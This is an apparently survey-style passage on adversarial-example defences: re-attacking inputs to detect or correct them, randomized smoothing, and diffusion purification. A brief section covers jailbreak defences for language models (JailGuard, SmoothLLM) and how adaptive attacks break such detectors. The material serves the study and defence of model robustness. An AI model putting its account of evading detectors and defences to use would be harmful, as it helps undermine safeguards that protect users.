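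The claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated is therefore no longer true in general, but Tramèr and colleagues' narrower claim that no tool can evaluate every defence comprehensively still stands. A successful automated attack shows that a defence is weak, but a failed one may not have used the right strategy.

### Comparing a model's answers

Detectors such as JailGuard apply the same idea to vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. The defender makes several altered copies of an input, collects the model's answers and treats strong disagreement between them as a sign of attack. Comparing answers is harder than comparing class probabilities, because two answers can use different words for the same thing and an ordinary question may have several good answers. An adaptive attacker would look for an input that produces the harmful answer consistently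 across the copies, much as earlier attackers looked for images whose logits stayed stable under noise. Good results against attacks designed without knowledge of the detector are little evidence of whether such inputs exist. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that most defences for language models are no longer tested against strong adaptive attacks, and it reports breaking 12 well-known ones fully or substantially.

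## Attacking the input again to recover its label

If an adversarial image lies just past the decision boundary, a defender can try to recover its true label by attacking it again. An attack that lowers the probability of the current label should soon push the image back across the boundary, and the class there should be the true one. The second attack follows the gradient, so it needs a much smaller change than random noise does to cross the boundary.

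### Counting the steps

In *Attack as Defense*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021) use the second attack only to detect the first. They attack every input and count the steps until its label changes, assuming that an adversarial image will need fewer steps than an ordinary one.

To check this assumption, they estimated the smallest perturbation that would change each image's label. On CIFAR-10 the average was 0.385 for ordinary images, 0.033 for images from the iterative gradient sign attack and 0.0005 for Carlini-Wagner images. For images from the one-step fast gradient sign method it was 0.274, much closer to the average for ordinary images. Each estimate took up to 19 minutes, so the detector counts attack steps instead.

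Zhao and colleagues set the threshold for one version of the detector using only ordinary images, and chose it to reject 10% of them. A second version compares an input's step counts under four attacks with those of known ordinary and adversarial images. The second version's average accuracy was 99.4% on MNIST, 92.3% on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on ImageNet, against attacks that were not designed to evade the detector.

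An attacker can raise the step count by pushing the input farther past the boundary. On CIFAR-10, raising the Carlini-Wagner confidence setting κ from 0 to 6 increased the average count from 1.4 to 24 and the length of the perturbation from 0.41 to 0.82. Tramèr and colleagues defeated Yu and colleagues' step count without using its gradient. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless later considered it infeasible to optimise the step count directly, because it has no gradient.

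Zhao and colleagues tested Carlini-Wagner attacks with κ up to 20. On MNIST, about 3% of the images at κ = 20 evaded detection by step count, but a second detector, an autoencoder, caught those. The attacks could have used larger perturbations, since the test allowed up to 8.4 and the average at κ = 8 was only 2.5. They also did not target the autoencoder.

The result for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network is more encouraging. The attack succeeded on 72% of images at κ = 0 without the detector, but on no more than 3% at any κ with it. Adversarial training makes it harder for the attack to push an image far past the boundary within the budget. However, the test used only one type of attack, so the evidence is limited.

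### From a second attack to the true label

A car that rejects an attacked image of a stop sign still needs the correct label in order to stop. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) therefore attacks each image that a detector has flagged again until its label changes, and takes the new label as the true one.

Their derivation starts with an attacker who has moved the original image x by the smallest perturbation δ that changes its label. The result is so close to the boundary that undoing a tiny fraction μ of the perturbation restores the label:

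f(x + δ − μδ) = f(x)

The second attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label of x + δ, and −μδ is approximately the answer. The defender has neither x nor δ, so the direction has to come from the network. Morimoto and colleagues assume that only the true class and the wrong one have logits high enough to matter, and that the network is linear. The true class's lead at a point z is then

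m(z) = w · z + b

The shortest way to reduce this lead is to move along −w, so δ points that way. The loss for the wrong label is log(1 + eᵐ), and its gradient is a positive multiple of w. Raising that loss therefore moves the image along w, opposite to the first attack.

With the fast gradient sign method, the re-attack works as follows:

1. Record the flagged image's current label and compute the gradient of the loss for that label once.
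2. Move every pixel value a small step in the direction of its gradient's sign.
3. Classify the image again, and repeat the step in the same direction until the label changes or the attack reaches its limit of 1,000 steps.
4. Output the new label.

The printed pseudocode reverses the condition for continuing, but the procedure is clear from the text. Morimoto and colleagues also tried the iterative gradient sign method and DeepFool as re-attacks.

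### Recovery after untargeted attacks

The experiment covered three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet) and seven attacks, with 1,000 images for each pairing of dataset and attack. The network had labelled every original image correctly, and every attack had succeeded. The re-attacks recovered the true label for 91.1% to 100% of the images, depending on the pairing, and the choice of re-attack made little difference.

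The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 with DeepFool as the re-attack. The cosine compares the first perturbation with the reverse of the second, so 1 means that the two perturbations point in exactly opposite directions. JSMA changes a few pixels, and HopSkipJump is a black-box attack that uses only the predicted label.

| First attack | True label recovered | Length of first perturbation | Length of second | Cosine | Cosine for a flat boundary |
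|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 99.1% | 1.139 | 0.0032 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Iterative gradient sign | 99.7% | 0.270 | 0.0005 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| DeepFool | 99.9% | 0.196 | 0.0030 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.8% | 0.157 | 0.0003 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| JSMA | 99.4% | 0.724 | 0.0041 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| LocalSearch | 91.3% | 5.756 | 0.0194 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| HopSkipJump | 99.1% | 0.468 | 0.0006 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

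The last column is a rough check on the linear model. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance D from the original input, a perturbation of length ℓ that ends on the boundary has a cosine of D/ℓ with the perpendicular. With the Carlini-Wagner length of 0.157 as D, the predicted cosines are close to the measured ones for four of the seven attacks. The second perturbation therefore almost exactly reverses the first only for the most efficient attacks. For the others, it reverses only the part of the first perturbation that crossed the boundary, which is enough to restore the label.

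The second perturbation was at most about 1.5% as long as the first, so nearly all of these images had very little overshoot. High recovery rates on such images are little evidence of how well a second attack would recover the labels of PGD images made with a fixed budget, or of images from high-confidence attacks.

Morimoto and colleagues also compared the re-attack with a majority vote over 25 noisy copies. On CIFAR-10, the vote recovered at most 82% of Carlini-Wagner images and 17% of LocalSearch images, and the results depended heavily on the noise strength. Because the vote recovered more than half of the images from some attacks, they infer that the wrong label's region bulges into the true label's region. Fawzi and colleagues inferred the same from curvature. The bulge can be too slight to affect the cosines in the table.

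### LocalSearch and targeted attacks

LocalSearch is a black-box attack that uses the class probabilities but no gradients. It tries changes to a few pixels at a time, keeps the one that most reduces the original label's probability, and stops when the label changes. It never moves back towards the boundary, so the image can end up farther past the boundary. On CIFAR-10, the DeepFool re-attack had to move LocalSearch images about 30 times as far as HopSkipJump images. HopSkipJump uses less information, but it returns to the boundary with a binary search.

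Even so, the re-attacks recovered the labels of about 91% of LocalSearch images on CIFAR-10, 94% on MNIST and 98–99% on ImageNet. A re-attack can continue until the label changes, whereas a vote uses a fixed amount of noise. When Morimoto and colleagues limited the fast gradient sign re-attack to 0.001 per pixel value on CIFAR-10, it recovered the labels of only 76% of LocalSearch images.

After a targeted attack, the re-attack may recover the wrong label. An untargeted attack usually reaches the class nearest to the original, and the re-attack then crosses the same boundary back. If the attacker has chosen a less likely class, the boundary nearest the adversarial example may lead to a third class. The smallest perturbation that reaches the target may even end where the target ties with both the true class and a third one, and a re-attack from there could enter either.

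The next table shows recovery rates when the target was the second or fifth most probable class for the original image. The re-attack used the fast gradient sign method.

| First attack | CIFAR-10, second | CIFAR-10, fifth | ImageNet, second | ImageNet, fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 95.7% | 12.2% | 91.7% | 15.6% |
| Iterative gradient sign | 99.7% | 85.6% | 99.7% | 89.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.7% | 87.7% | 97.2% | 83.3% |
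| HopSkipJump | 99.7% | 86.3% | 72.8% | 51.7% |

The fast gradient sign images needed very large perturbations to reach the fifth class, averaging 9.2 in length on CIFAR-10 compared with 1.1 for the second class. But recovery also fell for the iterative attack, whose average perturbation grew only from 0.27 to 0.44.

### The need for a detector

The method works only if a detector has already found the attacked images. The new attack continues until the image's label changes, so any correctly labelled image that the detector flags by mistake ends up with a wrong label.

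Morimoto and colleagues combined their method with Zhao and colleagues' detector. In one CIFAR-10 configuration, the combination correctly labelled 88.7% of attacked images and 86.6% of ordinary ones. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are adversarial, it would correctly label about 89 of them but mislabel about 1,300 ordinary images. The combination is therefore useful only if attacks are common or the detector has a much lower false positive rate.

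None of the experiments includes an attacker who anticipates the re-attack. Such an attacker could try to evade the detector, or accept detection and look for a point in the wrong region whose nearest boundary leads to another wrong class. The targeted results suggest such points are not rare, since existing attacks produced them without being designed to.

### Changing every input

Without a detector, the defender doesn't know whether the network's label for an image is right. Pushing every image away from its current label would cause ordinary images to be misclassified, while pushing every image towards it would leave adversarial images with the wrong label. In *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021) chose to push towards the current label. Their defence takes two sign steps that raise the network's confidence in that label, then classifies the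 result.

The defence hardly affects clean accuracy. It cannot correct an image that already fools the network, but it is meant to make such images harder to find. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 60.5% to 79.2%. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the defence can attack the original network instead, since any image that fools the original network also fools the defended one. They call the original network's robust accuracy a lower bound on the defended network's, but by their argument it is an upper bound.

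Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, instead attack all the classes at once. Their Hedge Defense looks for a nearby image x″ that maximises

L(x″, 1) + L(x″, 2) + … + L(x″, C)

where C is the number of classes. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the network cannot reduce them all. The sum is lowest when every class is equally likely, so maximising it moves the image towards a confident prediction. Wu and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes the true class's score change more slowly than the others. The wrong label should therefore lose its lead first. In their linear example, the defence makes things worse if the true class's score changes faster.

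Attacks with a budget of 8/255 were computed against two undefended CIFAR-10 networks, and accuracy was then measured with no defence, with random noise and with Hedge Defense. FAB is a minimum-distance attack related to DeepFool.

| Network and attack | No defence | Random noise | Hedge Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, DeepFool | 0.8% | 74.6% | 74.7% |
| Ordinary, FAB | 0.0% | 84.4% | 84.3% |
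| Ordinary, PGD | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained, DeepFool | 58.2% | 65.5% | 71.3% |
| Adversarially trained, FAB | 53.6% | 69.3% | 74.3% |
| Adversarially trained, PGD | 55.8% | 56.0% | 59.0% |

On the ordinary network, Hedge Defense did no better than noise, and neither corrected any PGD images. It outperformed noise only when the network had been adversarially trained, as expected from the argument about the true class's score. Wu and colleagues report that the defence also remained effective against the adaptive attacks they tried.

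Li, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Defense Transformers for Counterattacking Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to choose a rotation, scaling and shift for each image. On CIFAR-10, these transformations raised accuracy on images attacked with PGD from 0% to 91%. Accuracy on images attacked with the fast gradient sign method was 92.3%, higher than the 90.4% on clean images. The network may therefore have learned to recognise traces of the attacks it saw in training, which an adaptive attacker could try to avoid leaving.

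### The 2022 re-evaluation

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, examined nine defences that run an optimisation or another iterative procedure on each input. These are their results for four that alter the image, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Defence | Reported accuracy | Accuracy found | Same network without it | Computing time |
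|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfarra and colleagues | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Wu and colleagues | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Reversal using image structure | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Self-supervised purification | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |

Croce and colleagues tested Alfarra and colleagues' defence with a black-box attack that sees only labels. The attack succeeded equally often with and without the defence, as it should if the defence never changes a label. The earlier gain in robustness came from making the network so confident that the loss was nearly flat, which obstructed attacks that rely on gradients or scores.

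The attack on Hedge Defense targeted a version with five steps instead of 20, used BPDA, and averaged gradients over four random starts. The resulting images were then tested on the full version. The defence lowered accuracy on one network and made almost no difference on two others.

Croce and colleagues also found a flaw in how several groups had used AutoAttack. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to fool a network, so if researchers compute attacks on the undefended network and pass the results to the defended one, many of the "attacked" images may be clean. This matters because a failed perturbation can still move an image close to the boundary, where the defence may push it across. For one defence that changes the network instead of the image, correcting this flaw and using a stronger attack lowered accuracy from 60.9% to 52.2%, below the undefended network's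 53.9%.

Four of the nine defences weakened the network they were meant to protect, and most of the others gave small improvements. The exception was a defence that adds noise and then removes it with a generative model. It raised an ordinary network's accuracy from 0% to 33.7%, still well below that of good adversarially trained networks.

More recent work applies counter-perturbations to CLIP. Xing and colleagues change each image by up to 4/255 to move CLIP's representation of it as far as possible from the original. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) builds on this method. *ATAC* (2025) instead corrects an image's representation when several altered copies all shift it in a similar direction, and includes adaptive attacks on both this defence and Xing and colleagues' method. One of these attacks deliberately triggers the correction and uses EOT to find a perturbation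 that still produces the wrong label afterwards.

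## Randomized smoothing, where noise gives a guarantee

Robust accuracy measured with attacks can fall when someone finds a better attack. Randomized smoothing takes a vote over noisy copies of the input, much like Cao and Gong's region vote, but it avoids this problem with a proof that no perturbation shorter than a computed radius can change the result.

### A proof borrowed from privacy research

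*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) gave the first such proof that worked for networks large enough for ImageNet. Differential privacy protects individual records in a database by adding enough randomness to computed statistics that changing one record barely changes the probability of any output. Lecuyer and colleagues treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. Their defence, PixelDP, adds noise to the image or to an early layer of the network and averages each class's score over many draws.

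Two numbers, a and b, describe how private the computation is, with smaller values meaning more privacy. A perturbation within the chosen size limit cannot change the label if

top score > e²ᵃ · second score + (1 + eᵃ) · b

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.01, the top score must exceed 2.7 times the second score plus 0.03. An image with average scores of 0.8 and 0.2 passes this test, but one with 0.5 and 0.2 fails.

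### The certified radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a much stronger guarantee for Gaussian noise. They start from any classifier f, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give to a noisy copy of the image:

g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + η) = c)

Here η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. Let p_A be the probability of the most likely class and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same label to every image whose L2 distance from x is less than

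R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

R is called the certified radius. If σ = 0.5 and f gives 99% of the noisy copies one label and 1% another, then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, and R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. A perturbation of length 1 could change one pixel value by its full range, or 1,000 values by 8/255 each. The noise added to an ImageNet photograph is much longer, at about 194.

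### Why a half-space is the worst case

The proof considers the worst case for f, given only that f labels 99% of the noisy copies of x as A. Adding a perturbation r to x shifts every noisy copy by r. In the worst case, the region that f labels B contains 1% of the original copies and as many of the shifted copies as possible.

The ratio of the shifted cloud's density to the original's depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of r, and it increases with that distance. The most damaging classifier therefore gives label B to the points farthest in that direction. These points form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to r. For the half-space to contain 1% of the original cloud, the boundary must lie 2.33σ from x, which is 1.16 in this example.

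If the attacker moves the image 0.5 towards this boundary, 91% of the copies still receive label A. After a move of 1.0, 63% do, and at 1.16 the vote is tied. No other classifier that starts with 99% of copies labelled A can lose them faster as the image moves, so A wins the vote everywhere within the radius. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone, because f might be this half-space classifier.

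With two classes, the radius equals −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ), where μ is the share of noisy copies that f gets wrong. This is Ford and colleagues' formula for the distance to a flat boundary. For the smoothed classifier, it gives a minimum distance whatever the shape of the base classifier's boundary. The base classifier may still have an adversarial example at a distance of 0.1, but this won't change the vote if such points are rare enough among the noisy copies.

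### A guarantee that starts from the original image

The earlier defences tried to move an attacked image back into its true class, which worked only if the image was still close to that class. Smoothing relies instead on how stable the original image's label is under noise. If the original has a certified radius of 1.16, the vote gives the same label to every image within that distance. This holds whether the attacker stopped just past the base classifier's boundary or used a high-confidence attack to go farther within the radius. It also holds if the attacker knows the network, the noise level and the whole procedure, because the proof covers adaptive attacks.

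This is consistent with the earlier result that when an input is past a flat boundary, noise cannot restore the original label to most of its noisy copies. If f is a linear classifier with two classes, smoothing leaves its labels unchanged and R is exactly the distance from the input to the boundary, so smoothing proves how robust f is without making it more robust. Smoothing can make a real network more robust only because the network's boundary is not flat.

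The defender receives an image that an attacker may already have changed and computes R for it. If the attacker's perturbation was shorter than R, the original image would have received the same label. The certificate does not show that the label is correct.

### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
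2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many receive the candidate label.
3. Compute a lower limit for p_A that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If this limit is above ½, output the label and the radius, using 1 minus the limit for p_B. Otherwise, abstain.

If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit is 0.989 and the radius in the example falls only from 1.16 to 1.15. If 99 of 100 copies agreed, the limit would be 0.911 and the radius 0.67. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the limit is 0.99993, so the procedure cannot certify a radius larger than about 3.8σ.

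The last step is simple but can waste information when there are many classes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that the full formula can give a positive radius even when p_A is below ½. For example, if p_A is 0.45 and no other class is above 0.20, the full formula gives a radius of 0.18 at σ = 0.5, but Cohen and colleagues' procedure abstains.

Predicting a label without certifying a radius takes far fewer noisy copies. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per image and abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. The guarantee rules out a wrong label within the radius R, but it doesn't prevent abstention. An attacker can therefore make the classifier abstain much more often by finding a perturbation slightly shorter than R that leaves the vote almost tied. Cohen and colleagues suggest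 that one could instead certify a radius within which the leading class keeps a clear margin.

### Training on noise and the first ImageNet results

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the classifier usually labels noisy images correctly. Ordinary training includes no such images, so Lecuyer and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues trained their networks with added noise. Cohen and colleagues then measured certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that receive the correct label with a certified radius of at least a given size. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) lists their ImageNet results by noise level:

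| σ | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

The zeros occur because the certified radius cannot exceed 3.8σ, which is 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.9 for σ = 0.5. Cohen and colleagues' summary table lists σ = 0.5 as the best choice for a radius of 2.0, but the 19% must come from σ = 1.0. PixelDP had reached 16% at a radius of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 33%. Part of the improvement over PixelDP came from the better proof, which gives a much larger radius for the same p_A.

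The table also shows that accuracy on clean images falls as the noise gets stronger. An undefended ResNet-50, the same type of network, labels about 76% of clean images correctly. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) attributes some of this loss to the shape of the classes' regions. If a class occupies a bounded region or a narrow cone, strong noise moves most copies of an image out of it, even when the image itself is well inside. As σ grows, the certified radius therefore rises at first, then falls and eventually reaches zero. Moving copies out of a region also helped the earlier noise votes correct attacked images.

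### Putting a denoiser in front

*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) made it possible to use a classifier that had never been trained on noise. A denoising model cleans each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. The proof makes no assumptions about f, so it still applies when f is the denoiser and classifier combined. With purpose-built denoisers, this approach certified only 33% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5.

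Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the denoiser with an existing diffusion model. Diffusion models are image generators that learn to remove noise. During training, the model receives mixtures of the form

√α · x + √(1 − α) · noise

with many values of α, and learns to recover x. Smoothing produces x + σ · noise instead, so Carlini and colleagues multiply it by √α and choose α so that the noise levels match:

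σ² = (1 − α)/α

They then run the denoiser once and classify the result. At a radius of 0.5, this certified 71.1% of 1,000 ImageNet images, compared with 57% for the best earlier method. Clean accuracy at the lowest noise level was 82.8%, higher than an undefended ResNet-50's, although their classifier was much larger and was trained on extra data.

Generating a picture normally takes many denoising steps, but one step worked better here because the usual procedure adds fresh noise at each step and can introduce details that belong to another class. A single step gives a blurrier image that is closer to the original. In a test on CIFAR-10, however, a multi-step method without fresh noise raised accuracy at σ = 1.0 from 50.8% with one step to 54.0%, using 35 runs of the diffusion model per image.

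Training a denoiser on many noise levels also seems to help. Carlini and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 denoiser only on noise with σ = 0.5 and another on the full range of noise levels. On images with added noise of σ = 0.5, an ordinary classifier was 60.1% accurate after the first denoiser was applied and 72.3% accurate after the second.

### Certified accuracy since 2022

*DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) denoises each noisy copy 40 times, with ten steps each time, and takes a vote over the results. The winning label is f's output for that copy, and the usual vote across noisy copies then gives the certificate.

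Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, kept the single step but adapted the classifier to the denoiser's mistakes. If the denoiser misjudges the noise, its output is

x + σ · (actual noise − estimated noise)

They use gradients to find noise that makes this error especially likely to confuse the classifier, then train the classifier on the resulting images.

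In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) train a network to represent an image similarly at different noise levels. They then train it to classify noisy images directly, without a separate denoiser.

The table gives each method's highest clean accuracy on ImageNet and its best certified accuracy at each radius. The noise level usually differs between radii.

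| Method | Clean accuracy | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | 82.8% | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 84.0% | 77.8% | 67.0% | 54.6% | 42.2% | 25.8% |
| Lei and colleagues | 77.4% | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% | not given |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 79% | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues have the highest figures at radii of 1.5 and 3.0, and Xiao and colleagues have the highest at the others. The two rows differ by less than four percentage points at every radius, which is too little to rank them. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images, so a result of 74% has a standard error of more than four points.

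The size of the classifier also affects certified accuracy. When Lei and colleagues reran Carlini and colleagues' method with a smaller classifier, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 61.0% instead of 71.1%. Lei and colleagues' own result of 64.0% looks better against this rerun than it does in the table.

All four methods use one noise level, σ, for every image. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) choose σ separately for each image, because the best level varies from image to image. An attacker could invalidate the proof by changing the choice of σ, so they use a second smoothed classifier to make that choice and certify it as well. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. The method adds about 60% to the computation on CIFAR-10.

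Some papers report the average certified radius instead of the accuracy at each radius. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) show in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that this average gives most weight to progress on easy images. Raising p_A from 99% to 99.9% on an easy image adds 0.76σ to its radius, while raising it from 50% to 60% on a hard one adds 0.25σ. They found that existing training methods had increased the average while making classifiers less robust on hard images.

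### The cost of a certificate

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. At that rate, all 50,000 images in the standard test collection would take about 1,500 hours on one processor, which matches the figure in *RRISE* (2026). Denoising can make certification much slower. Lei and colleagues measured 3 minutes 52 seconds per image for Carlini and colleagues' method. A reduced version of Xiao and colleagues' method, with five inner votes instead of 40, took 52 minutes, and the full version would take at least eight times as long, or about seven hours. Lei and colleagues' own network took 1 minute 41 seconds, and a smaller version with fewer noisy copies took 6 seconds.

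The computation required is still a concern in 2026. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that certifying one input can require hundreds or thousands of runs of the network. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation based on a linear approximation of the network, and reports that certification is nearly ten times faster.

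Another option is to build a network whose output can never change by more than its input does. If such a network uses the sign of a single score to choose between two classes, a score of 0.8 guarantees that no perturbation shorter than 0.8 changes the label. This guarantee takes only one run of the network and avoids the 0.1% chance of error in randomized smoothing. These networks have long been less accurate on large image collections, but *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them to between one and two billion parameters and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% at a radius of 1 over earlier networks of this kind.

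### Small radii and the L-infinity norm

A certified radius of 1.16 gives little protection against an attacker who can change every pixel value. Changing d values by ε each gives an L2 norm of ε√d, so an L2 radius of R covers all L-infinity perturbations only up to

ε = R/√d

For a 224-by-224 colour photograph, √d is 388 and ε is about 0.8/255, which is less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. For a CIFAR-10 image, the same radius covers changes of up to 5.4/255.

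Covering the budget of 4/255 used in the ImageNet attacks on DRIFT would take a radius of 6.1. With 100,000 noisy copies, σ would have to be at least 1.6, even if every copy received the same label. A budget of 2/255 needs a radius of just over 3, and the highest certified accuracy in the table at that radius is 29%. These figures are minimums, so a smoothed classifier may withstand many attacks outside its certified radius.

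Higher resolution does not necessarily make this limit worse because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, larger images can tolerate stronger noise. Averaging each 4-by-4 block of a 224-by-224 image gives a 56-by-56 image with a quarter of the noise. The defender can therefore use four times as much noise on the larger image, which makes the radius four times as large. √d is also four times as large, so the L-infinity guarantee stays the same.

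### Voting over altered prompts

*SmoothLLM* (2023) applies a similar vote to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to produce content it was trained to refuse. The defender randomly changes some characters in several copies of the prompt, collects the model's answers, judges whether each one shows a successful jailbreak, and returns an answer that agrees with the majority. The method's guarantee assumes that an adversarial prompt stops working once enough of its characters change. Randomized smoothing for images needs no such assumption about the attack. The assumption is plausible for attacks that add an optimised string of nonsense, but less so for a persuasive request in ordinary language, which can still work with a few typing errors. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes the SmoothLLM work, reports lower success rates for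 four attacks, with two of them falling almost to zero. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes a vote over rewritten prompts with the same meaning, and reports a better balance between resisting attacks and answering ordinary requests well. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) points out that many such defences need a second language model to judge answers or rewrite prompts, and that this second model adds computation and may itself need defending.

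## Diffusion purification

Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model to clean noisy copies of an image before a certified vote. Other researchers use generative models without a certificate, hoping to withstand larger perturbations than a certificate can cover. In adversarial purification, a defender uses a generative model to rebuild the input as a more ordinary picture, then classifies the result. Blurring and compression apply the same rules to every picture, whereas a generative model has learned what real photographs look like.

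### PixelDefend and improbable images

Earlier defences relied on adversarial images being close to a decision boundary. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) started from the idea that these images are improbable. It used PixelCNN, a model trained on ordinary pictures that predicts each colour value in an image, row by row, from the values before it. Multiplying the probabilities it gives to the actual values yields the probability of the whole image. Adversarial images were typically several orders of magnitude less probable under this model than ordinary ones, although it was trained without the attacks or the classifier.

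An image can be improbable without being near a decision boundary, and vice versa, because improbability depends on the data and the boundary depends on the classifier. Random changes of up to 8/255 also made CIFAR-10 images improbable, but the network still labelled 87% of them correctly, compared with 0% after the iterative gradient sign attack made changes of the same maximum size. Moving an image back towards probable ones might work as a defence however far past the boundary the image lies, but the nearest probable image may belong to the wrong class.

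PixelDefend goes through an image's colour values in PixelCNN's order and replaces each with the most probable value within 16/255 of the input value, given the values already chosen. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this lowered clean accuracy from 92% to 85%. Accuracy after purification was 80% on DeepFool images and 78% on Carlini-Wagner images. On the iterative attack's images, it was 71% at a budget of 2/255, 46% at 8/255 and 25% at 16/255, so overshoot still seems to matter. Purification corrected fewer of the iterative attack's images than of the DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner ones, even though they were easier to recognise as improbable.

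Song and colleagues' main result is an increase in accuracy from 32% to 70% under the strongest attack at 8/255. To reach 70%, they combined a network that was also trained on fast-gradient-sign images with a version of PixelDefend tuned with knowledge of the possible attacks.

None of these attacks took the purification into account. Song and colleagues tried one that did, but the gradients vanished during backpropagation through PixelCNN, and ten hours of computation produced 100 images identical to the originals. They took this as evidence that such attacks are hard to find. BPDA avoids the problem by not using those gradients. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) lists PixelDefend's accuracy under such an attack as 9%.

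### DiffPure

Nie and colleagues' own defence, DiffPure, works as follows:

1. Mix the input with Gaussian noise, as in the diffusion model's training. The defender chooses a diffusion time t* between 0 (no noise) and 1 (almost pure noise), which sets the proportions.
2. Run the diffusion model backwards from t* to 0. Each small step removes some of the noise that the model estimates is present and adds a little fresh noise.
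3. Classify the result with an ordinary network.

PixelDefend keeps every value within a fixed distance of the input. DiffPure has no such limit, so it can redraw fine details completely.

To explain why t* must be long enough, Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of ordinary and adversarial images become more alike as noise is added. To explain why it must be short enough, they bound the L2 distance between the purified image and the original:

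distance ≤ length of the perturbation + terms that grow with t*

This bound is never smaller than the perturbation itself, so it doesn't show that purification moves an image closer to the original.

The perturbation can still be detectable under noise that is typically larger than it in each pixel value. At t* = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.17 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, more than five times a budget of 8/255. Its standard deviation along the direction of the perturbation is also about 0.17, but Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that PGD perturbations with this budget had an average L2 length of about 1.08 on CIFAR-10, more than six times as large. Anyone who had both the original and the attacked image could almost always tell which one was under the noise. The diffusion model has neither, and the defence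 depends on the model rebuilding something closer to an ordinary picture.

In Nie and colleagues' experiments, clean accuracy fell steadily as t* increased, while robust accuracy rose and then fell, similar to the recovery window for simpler transformations. The best values of t* on CIFAR-10 were about 0.075 for an L2 attack, 0.1 for an L-infinity attack and 0.15 for StAdv, an attack that moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values. One sentence in the paper swaps the first two values, but its tables and explanation support the order given here. For larger photographs of faces, where the classifier only had to recognise glasses, they used 0.4 and 0.5.

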